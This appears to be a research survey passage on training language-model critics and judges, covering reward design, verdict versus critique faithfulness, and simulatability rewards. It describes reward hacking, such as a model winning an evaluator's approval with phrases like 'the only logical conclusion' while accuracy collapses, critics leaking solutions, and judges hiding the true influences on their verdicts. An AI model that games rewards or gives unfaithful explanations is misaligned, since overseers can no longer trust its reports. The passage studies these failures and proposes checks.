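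Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, use corrections to select training data. Their system, SCRIT, has Qwen2.5 72B read a mathematics problem, another model's solution and a correct reference solution, then write a critique that ends with a corrected solution. The same model then checks the correction without the reference, and SCRIT keeps the critique only if the model judges the correction fully right. SCRIT kept 51.4 percent of the critiques it generated from 665,000 solutions.

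The researchers trained the model on 170,000 of these critiques, without the reference solutions. After training, it corrected 50.0 percent of deliberately wrong solutions, up from 39.7 percent. Its final accuracy after criticising its own solutions rose only from 61.7 to 62.9 percent. This model's first answers were 64.0 percent accurate in RealCritic, the same team's benchmark, so even the trained version might be more accurate if it kept its first answers.

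The filter itself contributed little. In a comparison with 10,000 training examples, removing it lowered accuracy after correction from 56.8 to 56.0 percent, and lowered a score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2 out of 100. This is possibly because the model can see the reference solution while it writes the correction, so it could copy that solution and pass the filter even if its critique was wrong.

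### When the reward goes to the wrong critique

The critic's reward depends partly on what the reviser does. Suppose a critic wrongly claims that the summary in the running example omits the dose. The reviser goes back to the trial report to look for the dose, notices the sample size and adds it to the summary. The revision is better, so training reinforces the false critique. If another critic correctly points out the missing sample size but the reviser copies the wrong number, training discourages a true critique.

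Averaging over several revisions of the same draft reduces the effect of any one careless revision. It doesn't help if a false critique reliably points the reviser to the right page of the report.

The final answer may also be right without the critique having helped. *ReCrit* (2026) points out that a right final answer shows a useful revision only if the first answer was wrong. It therefore bases the reward on both the first and last answers, although it trains the reviser and not the critic. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help detect sarcasm, gives no credit for feedback that produces no visible improvement, so that the critic doesn't learn to write generic advice.

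The exact form of the reward can change the critic's behaviour. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three rewards on school mathematics:

- **Final correctness.** The critic gets 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Change in correctness.** The critic gets the revision's score minus the draft's.
- **Correction bonus.** The critic gets 1 if a wrong draft becomes right, 0.2 if a right draft stays right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

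The first two rewards produced cautious critics that preserved right answers but fixed few wrong ones. They may have behaved alike because subtracting a draft's score from the reward for every critique of that draft doesn't change which critique earns the most. The correction bonus produced an aggressive critic that fixed more answers but often made right ones wrong. With each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right drafts or wrong drafts, and worse at recognising the other kind.

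Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards the critic only for correctly stating whether the draft is right. The second rewards successful revisions, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts so that the critic keeps its ability to judge drafts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5 7B solved 45.7 percent without a critic, 53.9 percent with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4 percent with the two-stage critic. The CTRL-trained critic's verdicts were right 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the two-stage critic.

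Neither kind of reward depends on why the judge reached its verdict. In the running example, a judge scored with a clinician's checklist would get a reward for the unfaithful complaint about the sample size but not for a faithful complaint about shortness. Training on revision success can therefore teach a judge that has bad reasons for its verdicts to state better reasons instead.

### Right verdicts with unsound critiques

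Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts could indirectly improve its critiques if it writes the critique first and relies on it. But a judge can reach the right verdict with a poor critique. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate about 10,000 critiques that had reached the right verdict. On difficult competition problems, Qwen2.5 14B's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8 to 80.6 percent, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5 to 15.0 percent. The critics often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, and their advice was vague.

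The rise in verdict accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Only 14.4 percent of the model's first answers were right. If the test kept the same proportion of right and wrong answers, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 86 percent.

Reinforcement learning worked better. *RefCritic* first rewarded correct verdicts, then added a reward for successful revisions, and accuracy after revision reached 21.2 percent. It reached 19.6 percent when the extra training rewarded only verdicts, so most of the gain came without a revision reward. Perhaps this is because the model revised only the drafts that the critic rejected, so better verdicts also improved the choice of which drafts to revise.

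Judges that choose between two texts are especially likely to be right for the wrong reasons, because a random choice is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that critiques were flawed in 26.1 percent of the correct choices made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 percent of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent of those made by RM-R1 7B, a model trained specifically as a judge. In mathematics, where guessing rarely works, the models seldom reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. Training that rewards only the choice reinforces flawed critiques along with sound ones.

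The remedy in that paper is to give the judge a bonus when its critique's main arguments match a human's, but only if its choice is also right. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained without the bonus averaged 61.6 percent across seven benchmarks. With the bonus, the seven scores average 63.4 percent, although the paper reports 64.8. The bonus also made the critiques more useful to an editing model that had only the critiques to guide its changes. Its programs passed 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent when the critiques came from the judge trained without the bonus. The judge trained without the bonus relied more on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the one trained with it more often used "incorrect" and "unrelated".

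Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, supervise critiques in more detail. One helper model lists the key points that a critique of two responses should cover, and a second marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique that covers two of four points, leaves one out and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. The researchers had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs, so the first helper learned from those what to list for the rest.

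With Gemma 3 12B as the judge, 17.1 percent of right choices came with flawed critiques, compared with 25.8 percent when the researchers left out the reward for critiques. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 70.3 percent with the reward and 68.2 percent without it. In a separate test, two editing models improved responses more with critiques from the new method than with critiques from competing methods.

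Both papers call a critique flawed when it differs too much from a human critique, which tests resemblance, not faithfulness. These judges write their critiques before choosing, so the gains in accuracy suggest that better critiques helped them choose. But a judge could keep favouring the longer response while learning to justify its choice as a person would. The measured rate of flawed critiques would then fall, and the remaining unfaithful ones would be harder to notice. To check for this, a tester could pad the rejected response with filler and compare, before and after training, how often the judge's choice changes and whether its critique mentions length.

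### Prediction as a reward

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward explanations for their simulatability, which is how well they help a predictor anticipate the model's answers. They trained the reasoning that models write before answering, not critiques. With planted cues, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers add a cue, such as the user's opinion, to a question with two possible answers.
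2. The model answers the question with the cue and without it.
3. The predictor reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer to the version without it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor gets it right.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

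In step 4, the model repairs its own explanation. Wang and Atanasova's *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) also uses self-critique to make explanations more faithful. In Hase and Potts' comparison, rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. It also scored higher on cues the model had not seen in training, at 81 percent against about 67.

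The score in that comparison is

G-mean = √(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues cleared)

where a cue is influential if it changed the model's answer, and the predictor clears a cue by correctly concluding that it didn't. A model that blamed the cue every time would score zero, so this measure can't be gamed by mentioning everything.

Training raised the share of influential cues detected from 12 to 87 percent on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, while false alarms stayed below 3 percent. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her without mentioning her opinion as an influence. After training, it still gave the same answer, but it admitted that it was deferring to her, writing that the act was inconsiderate and that it would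 adjust its response to her perspective.

This reward tracks faithfulness more closely than the others because a claim that the cue mattered earns nothing if the answer would have been the same without it. But it still doesn't require the model to observe its own reasoning. For example, a model might learn that opinions tend to sway it on difficult questions, and mention the opinion whenever a question looks difficult.

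The improvement was also narrow. Training Qwen3 235B on cues against an answer raised its score only from 53 to 57 percent, while training it on cues for an answer raised its score from 34 to 72 percent. Hase and Potts also tried training on ordinary related questions without cues, which raised predictor accuracy by a few points at most. Training on either type of question did not improve results on the other. A judge trained to disclose the influence of an author's name might therefore still fail to disclose the influence of length.

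Hase and Potts compare their method with earlier consistency training, which trains a model on synthetic explanations that agree with one it has already given. Consistency is easier to achieve than faithfulness. The judge in the running example would be consistent if it attributed every low score to a missing sample size, even if the sample size never affected a score.

### What happens to a test when a model trains on it

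A measure that works well before training can fail once a model has learned to raise it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward came from an evaluator's opinion of its answers. Late in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model learned to win approval by repeating its answer or adding phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Including known answers for 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

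A critique grader's ratings could fail in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model that estimated how well critiques matched human ones became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training. Its accuracy stayed high only when the researchers kept retraining it on new critiques. A tester can detect this failure by having people grade a sample of critiques from late in training, or by using a grader that wasn't used during training.

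Rewarding critiques that lead to successful revisions has a different weakness, because the critic can give away the solution. In the running example, it could write a better summary for the reviser to copy. That would help the writer, but it would show only that the critic can summarise a trial. One check is to give a reviser the task and the critique without the draft. If the reviser does as well as it does with the draft, the critique probably contains the solution. Another check is to have the critic attempt the tasks itself before and after training, because it may have improved at solving problems rather than at criticising drafts.

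CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and the *RefCritic* team filtered the imitation data to remove critiques that might leak answers. But a critic can still learn to leak answers during the reinforcement learning that follows. Revisions guided by CTRL had an average similarity to the original programs of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for revisions guided by the untrained critic. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to recommend major changes, but it would also be expected if the critic were describing new solutions. Cupiał and colleagues did check critics' messages for revealed answers, but those critics had not been trained on revisions.

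*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) builds a check for leaks into the reward, although it trains a model to rewrite questions, not to criticise answers. It measures how surprising the right answer is to another model, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × log P)

Here P is the probability of the right answer and L is its length in tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 5 percent, its perplexity is 20. If rewriting the question raises the probability to 80 percent, the perplexity falls to 1.25. The rewriter loses part of its reward if the perplexity falls by more than a set proportion. A critic would need a generous limit, because a good critique should also make the right answer more likely.

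When the reward comes from a predictor, the judge can earn it by becoming easier to predict, without explaining itself any better. Hase and Potts tested for this with a second predictor that saw the model's answers but not its reasoning. This predictor's accuracy stayed about the same with planted cues, so the improvement there came from the reasoning. Its accuracy rose on two of the four datasets with ordinary related questions, so the model's answers had changed.

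Such a change can be good. If the judge in the running example learned to lower scores for missing sample sizes, as its critiques claimed, the critiques would become faithful and the judge would probably improve. But the new critiques wouldn't explain its old verdicts. A developer who wants to explain an existing judge should store its verdicts on a set of texts before training and check that they stay the same afterwards. Running the final test with a predictor from another model family would also show whether the judge had learned wording that helps only the training predictor.

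Nobody seems to have compared how a critic responds to targeted edits before and after training it on revisions or verdicts. Such training could make critiques more useful but less faithful. In the running example, this would happen if the judge's critique cited shortness before training and the missing sample size afterwards, but only lengthening the summary raised the score both times.
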